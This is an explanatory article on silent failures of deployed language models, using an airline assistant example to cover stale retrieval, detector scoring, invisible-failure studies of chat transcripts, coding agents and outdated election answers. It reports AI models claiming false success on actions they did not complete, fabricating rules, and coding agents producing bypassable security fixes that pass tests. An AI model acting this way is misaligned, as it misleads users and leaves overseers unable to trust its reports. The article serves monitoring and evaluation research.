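# Silent failures in deployed language models and how transcript review finds them

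## What makes a failure silent

A large language model generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Companies use these models as chat assistants, customer-service desks and *agents*, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Some failures are obvious, such as an outage or an error page in place of a reply. In others, the user receives a fluent answer that is wrong, out of date or invented, but every technical indicator shows success and nobody complains.

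A *silent failure* is a failure of a deployed model that produces no error signal. An *error signal* is anything that tells the operator (whoever runs the system) about a problem without anyone reading the conversation, such as an error code, a failed check, an alert, or a complaint. To find silent failures, operators can read a sample of stored conversations or run automated classifiers over all of them. They can also make it easier for users to report problems, so that fewer failures are silent.

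### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's assistant, "Please move my Friday flight to Saturday. What will it cost?" The airline's application combines this message with the *system instructions*, which describe the assistant's job and rules, and sends both to the model over HTTP. Every HTTP response includes a three-digit status code, and 200 means success. *HTTP errors*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists error codes including 400 for a malformed request, 413 for one that is too large, 429 for a client over its rate limit and 529 for an overloaded service. None of these codes indicates whether the contents of the request are accurate. If the system instructions still contain last summer's rules, the code is still 200 because the text is valid and within the size limit.

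The application then searches the airline's documents and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, a step called *retrieval*. The application can record an error if the search times out, loses its connection or returns nothing. But a search that returns the fee table the airline replaced in March causes no error, and it finishes just as fast as a search that returns the current table.

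To change the booking, the model issues a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and the application runs that function on the reservation system. A format check can reject a call with a missing argument, and the reservation system can return an error, for instance if the fare allows no changes. But a well-formed call with the number of the wrong booking goes through. Any error the reservation system returns becomes input text for the model, so the customer learns of it only if the model mentions it.

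Each successful response from Claude includes a field that gives the reason generation stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers on how to handle each possible value. If the reply ran into the length limit, it recommends raising the limit or continuing the response. If the reply ended normally, the advice is "Use the response." Even a refusal comes back with status 200, so an operator who counts only error codes will count it as a success. The application may also check the format of the text, and an alarm may go off if the reply took too long.

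The last possible signal comes from the customer, who may press a thumbs-down button or write to the airline. If the customer instead types "that's wrong" into the chat and leaves, the operator learns of it only if a person or a program reads the stored conversation.

### Why a fluent wrong answer sets off nothing

Suppose the airline's assistant replies that the flight is on Saturday and the change costs $40, when the current fee is $90. The request was well formed, the search returned passages, the text ended normally and on time, and a customer who does not know the fee has no reason to object. These checks all test properties that right and wrong answers share. The model produces both by the same process, which never compares the answer with the airline's current price list.

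Engineers knew a version of this problem before language models. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* lists errors among the four "golden signals" to watch in a large service. It counts both explicit failures, such as an HTTP 500 code, and implicit ones, where the service returns a success code (200) with the wrong content. Load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, can catch most explicit failures. According to the chapter, catching wrong content takes end-to-end tests, which send a request through the whole system and check what comes back. An airline can run such tests with a few dozen fixed questions whose answers it knows, but it has no stored answer to check against when a customer asks about their own booking.

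*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between *operational monitoring*, which checks whether the service stays up, and *functionality monitoring*, which checks whether it still works as intended. Status codes and latency alarms are used for operational monitoring. Functionality monitoring needs *ground truth*, a trusted set of right answers. According to the practitioners and papers NIST consulted, ground truth is often late, expensive or missing once a system is live.

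### Logs, transcripts and outcomes

A *log* is any stored record of a system's operation. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) uses the word for everything from model inputs and outputs to timestamps and error codes. A *transcript* is a log that records one conversation or agent run in full, including user messages, model replies, tool calls and tool results.

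An operator can have plenty of logs but no transcripts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, requires the record of a model call to include the type of any error. It recommends including the reason the model stopped and the number of input and output tokens (word pieces). Recording the text of the messages is opt-in, with a warning that it is likely to contain sensitive information. An airline that never opts in can know that its assistant wrote 180 tokens and ended normally, but have no record of what it wrote.

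The *outcome* is what actually changed in the world or in a database, not what the model said had changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the same reason, WebArena, a test suite for web-browsing agents, checks the back-end system for the order instead of relying on the confirmation page.

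Three more terms concern detection. A *log classifier* is any automated method that labels transcripts, including keyword rules, small trained models and language models. An *LLM judge* is a large language model used as a log classifier and prompted with instructions for assessing a transcript. A *user report* is any deliberate feedback from a user, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or a bug report.

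### Three observers

The monitoring system, the user and the operator can each miss a failure, and published definitions of "silent" differ in whose view they take.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, study failures in gateways, the software that routes requests to several model providers. They call a failure loud if standard monitoring detects it and silent if it returns code 200 and passes every health check. In one silent case, two processes handled the same conversation at once, and the later one overwrote the other's changes. Turns vanished from the history, the model answered from what was left, and every request returned 200. Pandey and Singh argue that detectability almost entirely determines severity, because engineers fix loud failures within hours or days while silent ones persist. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is a catalogue of five failures, two of them silent,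 compiled by two employees of a gateway vendor.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) defines a failure as invisible when something went wrong and the user gave no overt indication of it. In what the paper calls the confidence trap, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In the silent mismatch, the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but its response is plausible enough that the user doesn't point out the mismatch. Users may also notice a failure and leave without mentioning it.

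*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) defines a silent failure as one whose error signal never reaches a human in actionable form. This includes failures that trigger alerts nobody reads, or alerts that no longer show what caused them by the time they arrive, because both leave the operator as uninformed as no alert would.

These definitions cover different failures, so a count of silent failures under one can't be used as a count under another. If the customer types "no, the *return* flight", the failure is visible by Potts and Sudhof's test, but the monitoring system registers nothing and the operator may never find out. Conversely, a failed database query may set off an alarm and then succeed on a second try before the customer notices anything.

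### Gray failure, and what language adds to it

Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, a talk about experience with cloud computing at Microsoft Azure, contrast *gray failure*, a subtle underlying fault, with fail-stop failure, in which a component stops. They argue that the key feature of gray failure is *differential observability*, meaning that applications that use a system have problems that the system's own failure detectors may not register.

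*Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example in which three applications share one system. Their average response times are 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, so the system's average is 53, and its alarm goes off above 60. If the first application's average rises to 70 while the others stay the same, the system's average rises only to 59.66 and no alarm goes off. But the first application's responses are now 40% slower, which may be enough to break it. AWS concludes that the applications need their own detectors.

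That remedy is harder to apply to a language model. In the AWS example, the first application can measure its own delay. The airline's customer has no similar way to check the model's reply, and often asked the question because they didn't know the answer. A wrong sentence about fees also looks exactly like a right one, whereas a delay is noticeable. And a model can treat an error message in its input as content and write fluent, false prose about it. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible" and treats it as the successor to gray failure.

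### How to score a detector

If status codes can't identify the bad conversations, another method has to, and it will make mistakes too. Suppose an expert checks 200 of the airline's conversations against its records and finds 20 real failures. A log classifier flags 30 of the same 200 as failures.

| | Expert: failure | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 15 | 15 | 30 |
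| Classifier does not flag | 5 | 165 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures the method flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of sound conversations it leaves unflagged, here 165 of 180, or about 92%. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are real failures, here 15 of 30, or 50%.

Precision falls when failures are rare. Suppose sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but only 1 conversation in 100 is a failure. Out of 10,000 conversations, the classifier then flags 75 of the 100 failures and 825 of the 9,900 sound ones, so precision drops to about 8%. Precision takes less work to measure than sensitivity, because a reviewer needs to check only the flagged conversations. To measure sensitivity, someone has to look for failures in the much larger set that the classifier did not flag.

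*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The expert and the classifier agree on 15 + 165 = 180 of the 200 conversations, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Chance alone would produce a good deal of that. The expert labels 10% of conversations as failures and the classifier 15%. Two labellers working at random at those rates would both choose "failure" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 of cases and both choose "sound" in 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which makes 0.78 in all. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

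κ = (0.90 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A classifier that flags nothing would also agree with the expert on 180 conversations out of 200, and its kappa would be 0.

Real projects show the same gap. Potts and Sudhof had two language models label failures in 10,000 transcripts. When the models worked from the raw text, they agreed on 86% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84 when the models first tagged each turn for signs such as user frustration, then judged from only a summary of those tags. Neither measure shows whether the labels are correct, because two labellers with the same outdated idea of the airline's fees will agree about them and both be wrong.

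### Four types of failure and the evidence each needs

The airline's assistant can fail silently in at least four ways, and a reviewer reading the transcript will not catch all of them. Catching some requires a fact from outside the conversation, and catching others requires knowing the outcome, especially when the system skipped work without recording any trouble. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a benchmark in which workflows in the LangGraph framework dropped a step in 3 of 19 scenarios with no error or warning. The output looked normal, and only an end-to-end audit of the task could reveal the omission. Sometimes there is no text to review. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) labelled 24 incidents from one agent system, and 16 of them left nothing in the content that users received.

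| Failure type | In the airline example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| *Stale retrieval*: an answer built on retrieved or cached material that was once right and no longer is | The assistant quotes the fee from the table the airline replaced in March | Transcript plus outside facts: the current fee table |
| *Quiet misinterpretation*: a plausible answer to a different request from the one the user meant, with no question from the model and no objection from the user | The customer has two Friday flights, and the assistant moves the wrong one | Transcript alone, if the customer's words show which flight; otherwise outside facts about what the customer wanted |
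| *Fabrication*: content that the model presents as fact, source or observation without any basis in its input or in the world | The assistant cites a free-change rule that does not exist | Transcript alone, if the assistant attributes the rule to a document in the transcript; otherwise transcript plus outside facts |
| Tool errors, including *false success*: a claim by an agent that it completed an action when the outcome shows that it did not | The assistant confirms Saturday, and the booking still has Friday | Transcript alone, if it contains an error that the reply ignores; otherwise the outcome: the reservation database |

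## How often failures pass without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible when the user gives no overt sign of a problem. They tried to count such failures in 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's anonymous users got free access to the model in exchange for letting the organisers collect their transcripts and publish them with identifying details removed.

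Language models tagged 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations as failures. Of those, 79%, or about 49,000, were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Another 12% were visible, meaning the user corrected the model, complained or repeated the request. The other 9% were mixed, for instance because the user corrected a factual error but missed that the model had dropped one of the requirements. How far these figures apply to other systems depends on how the models assigned the labels and what kinds of conversation were in the sample.

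### Eight patterns

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible and mixed failures into eight patterns. One conversation can show several of them.

| Pattern | What happens | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The conversation stops with the user's goal unmet, and the user never says so | Common |
| Mystery failure | The user did not get what they wanted, but none of the other patterns explains why | Common |
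| Silent mismatch | The model pursues a different goal from the user's, and the reply is plausible enough that nobody objects | Common |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with full confidence, and the user accepts it | Common |
| Partial recovery | The model or the user notices a failure and corrects course, but the user still gets only part of what they wanted | Less common |
| Drift | The replies lose touch with the original request, gradually or all at once | Rare |
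| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same reply | Rare |
| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change | Rare |

The frequencies are estimated from how well two labelling models agreed. For drift, the models agreed on 94% of conversations but kappa was only 0.32, which suggests that the label is rare and that they mostly agreed by leaving it off. For the confidence trap, they agreed on 97% of conversations with a kappa of 0.92, which is possible only if both used the label often. The order of the four common patterns is uncertain.

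The death spiral doesn't fit well under "invisible", because a user who keeps correcting the model has clearly objected. Most of these conversations presumably belong to the mixed group.

An earlier version of the study used a different sample and annotator. Its share of invisible failures was almost the same, at 78%, but drift was the most common pattern. The breakdown by pattern is therefore much less stable than the overall share.

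### From signals to a verdict

The labelling had two stages. In the first, models went through each transcript turn by turn and tagged it with signals from a list of more than 60. These covered user behaviour, such as correcting the model or abandoning the thread, and model behaviour, such as a factual error, false confidence or a silent assumption. In the second stage, a model read only the resulting signal report and decided whether a failure had occurred, whether it was visible and which patterns it matched.

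*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) describes the same procedure in more detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each tag the signals, and Opus 4.6 then gives the verdict. The models also developed the tagging protocol over several rounds, with guidance from the two researchers.

Suppose the airline's customer has two Friday flights, asks to move "my Friday flight", and leaves after the assistant moves one of them without asking which. The signal report might list an ambiguous request, a silent assumption and no further message from the user. The second-stage model, which does not receive the conversation, would probably classify this as an invisible failure and a silent mismatch.

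The kappa between two models was 0.62 when they had only the raw transcripts, 0.84 when they had only the signal reports, and 0.77 when they had both. A short list of tags leaves less to interpret than a conversation, which would raise agreement even if the tags were wrong. The tags are also less reproducible than the verdicts. Their average kappa was 0.58 for signals about the user and 0.47 for signals about the model. For factual errors it was 0.49.

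Two models can also agree because they share a mistake, which is a bigger problem for invisible failures than for visible ones. A user who writes "that's wrong" leaves some evidence of a failure in the transcript, but without such a complaint, the labelling model has to judge whether the answer was wrong or off target. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their quality ratings reflect the judgement of the classifier and the analysis team, not users' actual satisfaction.

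For the earlier version, Claude Opus re-examined 1,038 conversations tagged as failures and confirmed 93% of them. That check could catch false alarms but not failures that the tagging had missed, and it again relied on a model's judgement.

### Most users sent one message

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent one message and got one reply. These users sent no second message in which to object, so almost any failure there counts as invisible. Among conversations with several turns, the invisible share of failures drops to 50%.

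Together, these facts nearly reproduce the headline number. Suppose that every single-turn failure is invisible, and half of the multi-turn ones. The overall share is then 79% if 58% of the failures come from single-turn conversations:

0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%

That 58% is close to the single-turn share of the whole sample, so the 79% largely reflects how many people asked one question and left. Some of them believed a wrong answer, while others noticed the error and went to a search engine, and the transcripts look the same in both cases. For a customer-service assistant whose users usually exchange several messages with it, 50% is a better starting point than 79%.

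The walkaway pattern has a related weakness, because it relies partly on how a conversation ends as evidence of failure. The labelling models were told to look for an unresolved goal, an incomplete final reply and no further message from the user. All single-turn conversations meet the last condition. When two models looked for walkaways in the raw transcripts, they agreed on only 49% of conversations (kappa 0.16). They agreed on 91% when they worked from signal reports.

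The conversations are also old, from 2023 and 2024, and some may be near-copies of each other. Of the 26,958 conversations that Potts and Sudhof labelled for the fluency paper, 4,335 were based on a single viral template for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. All of these date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the sample for those months. The template seems to have worked badly with the models of the time, which often produced prompts that did not match the user's specification. If the original 100,000 conversations contain a similar proportion, this template could account for many of the failures.

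The share of failures that pass without a complaint also varies widely between users. For the fluency paper, a model graded how skilfully each user worked with AI. The analysis left out the Midjourney conversations and another large block of unusual traffic.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |

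Fluent users took on harder tasks, which partly explains why they had more failures. They also pushed back more. But part of the difference in visibility comes from the grading, because questioning a reply and asking for changes raises a user's fluency score and also makes a failure visible. Potts and Sudhof still find a link between fluency and visibility after controlling for conversation length and task complexity, but those controls don't remove this overlap between the two measures.

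In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had 26 students report on their own ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. The students described what they wanted and how the conversation went, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that the conversation had missed its goal. Across 194 usable reports, the failure rate was 23.1%, though satisfaction averaged 4.19.

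Multi-turn conversations failed 2.5 times as often as single-turn ones. Many students left after one reply because they had what they needed, so leaving that early doesn't necessarily mean a user has given up. The sample is small, though, and the students chose which conversations to report. A student who believed a wrong answer would also have reported a success, so Ojewale and colleagues could not count confidence traps.

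### The same prompts with newer models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether better models would solve the problem by having three newer frontier models answer 2,000 single-turn prompts from WildChat. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The drop in the failure rate is more informative than the finding that the remaining failures were still invisible. No users responded to the new replies, so those failures could hardly have been visible, and the experiment can't show whether real users would have caught them. The starting rate of 41.7% is also well below the 62.6% for the full sample, and the improvement may be smaller in long conversations, where a model has more chances to lose track of a request.

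Even so, the drop of more than three quarters in the failure rate on these prompts fits poorly with a forecast in the earlier version of the study. Claude Opus had examined failed conversations and judged that the dynamics behind 94% of them would probably persist in a much more capable model.

Some signals became more frequent despite the overall improvement. The newer models made more silent assumptions, filling gaps in the request without telling the user, and gave more over-long answers. Both changes are plausible but hard to measure. In tests of agreement between labelling models, kappa was only 0.20 for silent assumptions and 0.10 for replies that delivered more than the user had asked for.

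### Code that passes its tests

Programmers should notice failures more easily than most users because they can run the code. In the earlier version of the WildChat study, software development was the only one of the ten most frequent domains with a strong association with visible failures. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They found that 91.49% of the visible resolutions of a problem required an explicit correction from the user, but this figure covers only problems that somebody noticed.

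In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for a kind of failure that running the code may not reveal. They gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are software that organises a model's work into steps, sometimes by assigning roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The experiment produced 1,030 valid traces, each recording one framework's attempt at one task.

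Bai and colleagues then screened the code in four steps:

1. They checked that the code had no syntax errors.
2. They ran the available functional checks.
3. They applied a static security scanner, which inspects code without running it.
4. They calculated a risk score, which rises when outside input occurs together with a dangerous operation.

Code that passed the first two steps but raised a concern in either of the others became a candidate. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates as silent failures. In 39 of the 170, the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it.

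In one task, the agent had to fix code that built a shell command from outside input and ran it, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The code passed because the tests used only harmless input.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 52 it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it added a defence that was incomplete or easy to bypass. Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the failures critical. Where a framework included a reviewer role, the reviewer rarely caught the flaw.

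The 170 confirmed cases are 16.5% of the traces, but this isn't an estimate of how often coding agents fail silently, because Bai and colleagues chose the tasks for their security content and selected later batches to find more examples of particular patterns. The cases are also concentrated, with 107 of the 170 coming from 26 of the 150 tasks. On each of those 26 tasks, three or more frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability.

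Other features of the study lower the count. The scanner and the risk score will have missed some vulnerabilities, and the researchers did not look for silent failures unrelated to security, such as poor performance or privacy problems. The manual review involved judgement, and when a second researcher independently coded 35 cases, the two agreed with a kappa of 0.71. Bai and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about coding agents in general.

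### Three rates with different denominators

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, analysed transcripts of interactions that looked successful in the logs and found that nearly one in seven had failed the user (*Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success*). It gives no sample size and does not explain how it decided what counted as a failure. Its examples include interactions that were too slow, too wordy or too difficult to verify, so a correct answer can count as a failure.

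Salesforce also describes wrong answers as loud failures that are easy to find, which is true if the user knows the right answer but not in a confidence trap, where the user doesn't know it.

| | Potts and Sudhof | Bai and colleagues | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 79% | 16.5% | Nearly one in seven, or about 14% |
| Share of what | Conversations tagged as failures | All valid traces, from tasks chosen for security content | Interactions that looked successful |
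| What makes the failure silent | The user gives no overt sign of it | The code passes syntax and functional checks | The logs indicate success |
| Who decided that it was a failure | Language models | A scanner and a risk score, then a human reviewer | Not stated |

The choice of denominator can change a rate considerably, even within one dataset. Potts and Sudhof's figures imply about 49,400 conversations with only invisible failures. These make up 79% of failed conversations, 49% of all conversations, and 57% of the roughly 86,900 conversations in which the user gave no sign of a problem, including those that went well.

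The 57% figure is the most comparable to Salesforce's, because both start from apparent successes, but it is about four times as high. The WildChat models were older, the tasks were different, and the two analyses may have set different standards for failure. Salesforce has not published enough detail to tell these explanations apart.

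## Out-of-date information in retrieved answers

Suppose the airline used to refund tickets up to 60 days after purchase, then cut the window to 30 days on 1 March. In May, a customer who bought a ticket 45 days ago asks the assistant whether they can still get a refund. The right answer is no, but the assistant replies that customers can get a refund within 60 days of purchase and links to the airline's refund policy.

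The link works, and the linked document does contain the 60-day rule. This is stale retrieval, which can arise at any step of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the usual way to give a model information missing from its training data.

### How the old policy reaches the model

First, software splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An *embedding model* converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the passages and vectors in an *index*. The index is a copy, so it doesn't change when the airline updates the policy on its website. If the airline rebuilds the index once a quarter, the assistant can keep quoting the 60-day rule for weeks. If staff upload the new policy as a separate file, a rebuild may add the 30-day version without removing the 60-day one.

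Splitting a document into passages can also separate a rule from its date. The old policy might have "Valid from 1 June 2024" on its cover and the refund rule on page six. Unless the software attaches the date to every passage, the model receives the rule without it.

When the customer asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector too and looks for the passages with the most similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, where q is the question's vector and p is a passage's:

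similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

This formula does not depend on the date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60, where both versions are almost equally similar to the question.

The software then ranks the passages and keeps the best few. Many systems add a *reranker*, a second model that scores each passage together with the question. But it too scores relevance, and two passages that differ in one number are equally relevant to a question about refunds. If the index contains several old versions, they can take all the places and exclude the current one. Systems that search the web may also receive a cached copy of a page that has since changed.

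Finally, the application puts the chosen passages into the prompt, and the model writes its reply from them. If both refund policies are in the prompt, the model has to choose between them. If only the old one is, nothing there contradicts the 60-day rule.

### Why the answer passes a source check

A full transcript of the refund conversation contains the customer's question, the search query, the retrieved passages and the reply. If the search returned only the old policy, the reply agrees with everything else in the transcript.

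Some operators run an automatic *groundedness check*, which splits the reply into separate claims and looks for a retrieved passage that supports each one. The check passes here because the reply and the passage both give a window of 60 days. A check that the cited document exists also passes. If the model had answered "30 days", the groundedness check would have failed the reply, because no retrieved passage supports that number.

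If the search returned both the outdated and the current version, a reviewer can see the conflict. The reply may still pass the groundedness check, since one supporting passage is usually enough. The check would also have to look for passages that contradict the reply to catch the problem.

The customer is unlikely to object, because it is the answer they hoped for. When the refunds desk rejects the application a week later, the customer complains to the desk, and probably nobody connects the complaint with the transcript.

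### When the model doesn't search

A model with a search tool sometimes answers from its training data instead of searching. The customer gets the same wrong answer as with stale retrieval, even though the model retrieved nothing. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training stops well before polling day, so the model has to search for anything current about an election.

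De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models on voting questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. All six could search the web. Overall, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete. When an answer had no citations, the model had probably not searched. Only a third of those answers were accurate and complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish.

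Failure to search is easier to look for than stale retrieval, because the transcript shows whether the model made a search call. An operator can list every conversation about prices, deadlines or rules in which the model didn't search.

### Experiments with outdated passages

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, a large test of the refund problem, from Wikipedia. They compared monthly snapshots from June to November 2024 to find sentences in which a fact had changed. Language models then wrote a question about each change, with the current answer and the outdated one. The test has 96,124 questions and a search engine that holds both old and new versions of the articles.

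| How the search engine ranked documents | Current document in the top five | Outdated document in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| By text match alone | 87% | 88% |
| By text match, with a discount for age | 70% | 50% |

The discount removed many outdated documents but also reduced the share of current documents retrieved by 17 percentage points. This may be because a discount based on age also lowers the scores of old documents that are still current. For example, one simple discount multiplies the match score by exp(−age² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly scores fall. With σ at 365 days, a 70-day-old refund policy keeps 98% of its score and a 700-day-old one keeps 16%, which is what the airline wants. But if the rules on travelling with pets haven't changed for 700 days, they also keep only 16%, and a newer page that barely mentions pets can outrank them.

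Ouyang and colleagues then used 10,000 of the questions to test how three open models from 2024 handle an outdated passage in the prompt. The prompt included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. In the comparison below, the model always received seven passages, one of which contained the current answer. The other six were either all irrelevant, or five irrelevant and one outdated. Answers were counted as wrong if they were incorrect or misleading. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

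| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 80% | 5% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 70% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 54% | 5% | 21% |

A single outdated passage at least tripled the rate of wrong answers, even though the correct passage was there too. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated passages, but more often gave an "I don't know" answer when it returned neither current nor outdated ones. An index with only the old refund policy may therefore be worse for the airline than one with no refund policy.

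The order of the passages also affected accuracy, in opposite directions for different models. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75% when the older one did. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42% correctly with the newer passage first and 70% with the older one first. An operator who changes models would have to test the order again.

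The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resembled the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues count this as a limitation because outdated information on the web is more varied. But the setup is a fair model of a company with two versions of the same policy.

### Newer models and false dates

Newer models seem to handle old passages better, as long as the dates are right. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 had the best overall accuracy, at 49% without web search and 70% with it.

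To find out why the two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still failed, Hu and colleagues took each wrong answer through up to three steps:

1. They checked whether the search had returned the pages that contained the answer, or equivalent ones.
2. They ran the model again with only the right pages.
3. If it now succeeded, they put the other retrieved pages back and ran it once more.

If the model failed again at the third step, the other pages must have misled it. This was the main cause of failure, which is fairly good news for transcript reviewers, because the evidence against a wrong answer is often already among the retrieved pages. The researchers' automated diagnosis agreed closely with human checks (kappa 0.93).

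In a second experiment they controlled which pages the model received. The results for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, were:

| Pages supplied along with the right ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a similar but different question | 55.6% |
| Both of these, plus republished and fabricated pages, with web addresses shown | 43.1% |
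| The same mixture, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy by about 6 points, roughly half the drop that one outdated passage caused for Llama 3.1 70B in the Wikipedia test. The two tests used different questions, so the difference doesn't measure progress. The drop was this small partly because a model can do well against outdated pages by picking the newest one. When the researchers swapped the dates of the right and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

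This shortcut fails on the republished pages because they are old pages with a new date. A company can create the same problem by accident. If someone at the airline fixes a typo in the old refund policy in April, that policy will have a later "last modified" date than the one that replaced it in March. Moving all files to a new storage system could give both versions the same date.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

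Voting rules change between elections, and old versions often stay online, so questions about these rules are a good test of whether consumer chatbots give out-of-date answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products before the US midterms of November 2026. Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

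*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

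The 13.9% combines outdated answers with other errors, so it is an upper limit on the share that were outdated. Gardner doesn't give the size of the October sample, so the differences between products are hard to judge. Those differences are consistent with the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, who found 89% of English answers from GPT-5.5 accurate and complete, against 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers queried both models through developer interfaces, and they caution that voters may get different answers in the consumer apps.

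De la Fuente and colleagues did separate outdated answers from other inaccurate ones. In June 2026 they asked the six models 15 voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with reference answers based on official sources. In English, 6% of answers were outdated and another 6% were otherwise inaccurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers most often, at 20%. The researchers deliberately chose several states that had recently changed their rules, so the national rate of outdated answers is probably lower.

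One question was about how long Arizona voters have to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days after Election Day, which in 2026 would have been Tuesday 10 November. The 2026 deadline was five calendar days after Election Day (3 November), which is Sunday 8 November. Because nearly all the models made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the current rule was hard to find online, in which case a better model wouldn't have helped much.

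Answers that cited official sources could still be out of date. Government pages made up 60% of all citations in answers to these questions, but a model's mix of sources had no clear relation to its accuracy. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the midterms, found that accuracy was rising, though answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

### What a reviewer needs

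To catch the refund error, a reviewer needs to know which policy was in force on the day of the conversation, because the same reply would have been correct in February. It helps if the transcript includes a version number and an effective date for each retrieved passage. The effective date is more useful than the date of the last edit, which may reflect only a corrected typo.

The transcript should contain the retrieved passage, not just a link to it. If the airline later replaces the old policy at the same web address, a reviewer who follows the link in June will find the 30-day rule and may conclude that the model misread its source or invented the number. The airline would then try to fix the model when the problem was in the index.

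Reviewers also can't rely on an old document being labelled as old. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses test documents without labels such as "archived" or "superseded", so the date is the only sign of age. Many real policies also lack these labels because nobody goes back to label a file when a new one replaces it, so a keyword search for the labels would miss them.

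### Automatic freshness checks

The earliest chance to catch a conflict is when someone uploads a document. The system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses an LLM judge to compare each new passage with similar ones already in the index, and leaves the user to resolve any conflict. It also displays a warning if the top passages for a question disagree. At the airline, the upload check would put the 60-day and 30-day rules side by side in March, before any customer asked. This works only if the judge detects the conflict and the person uploading the file knows which rule applies.

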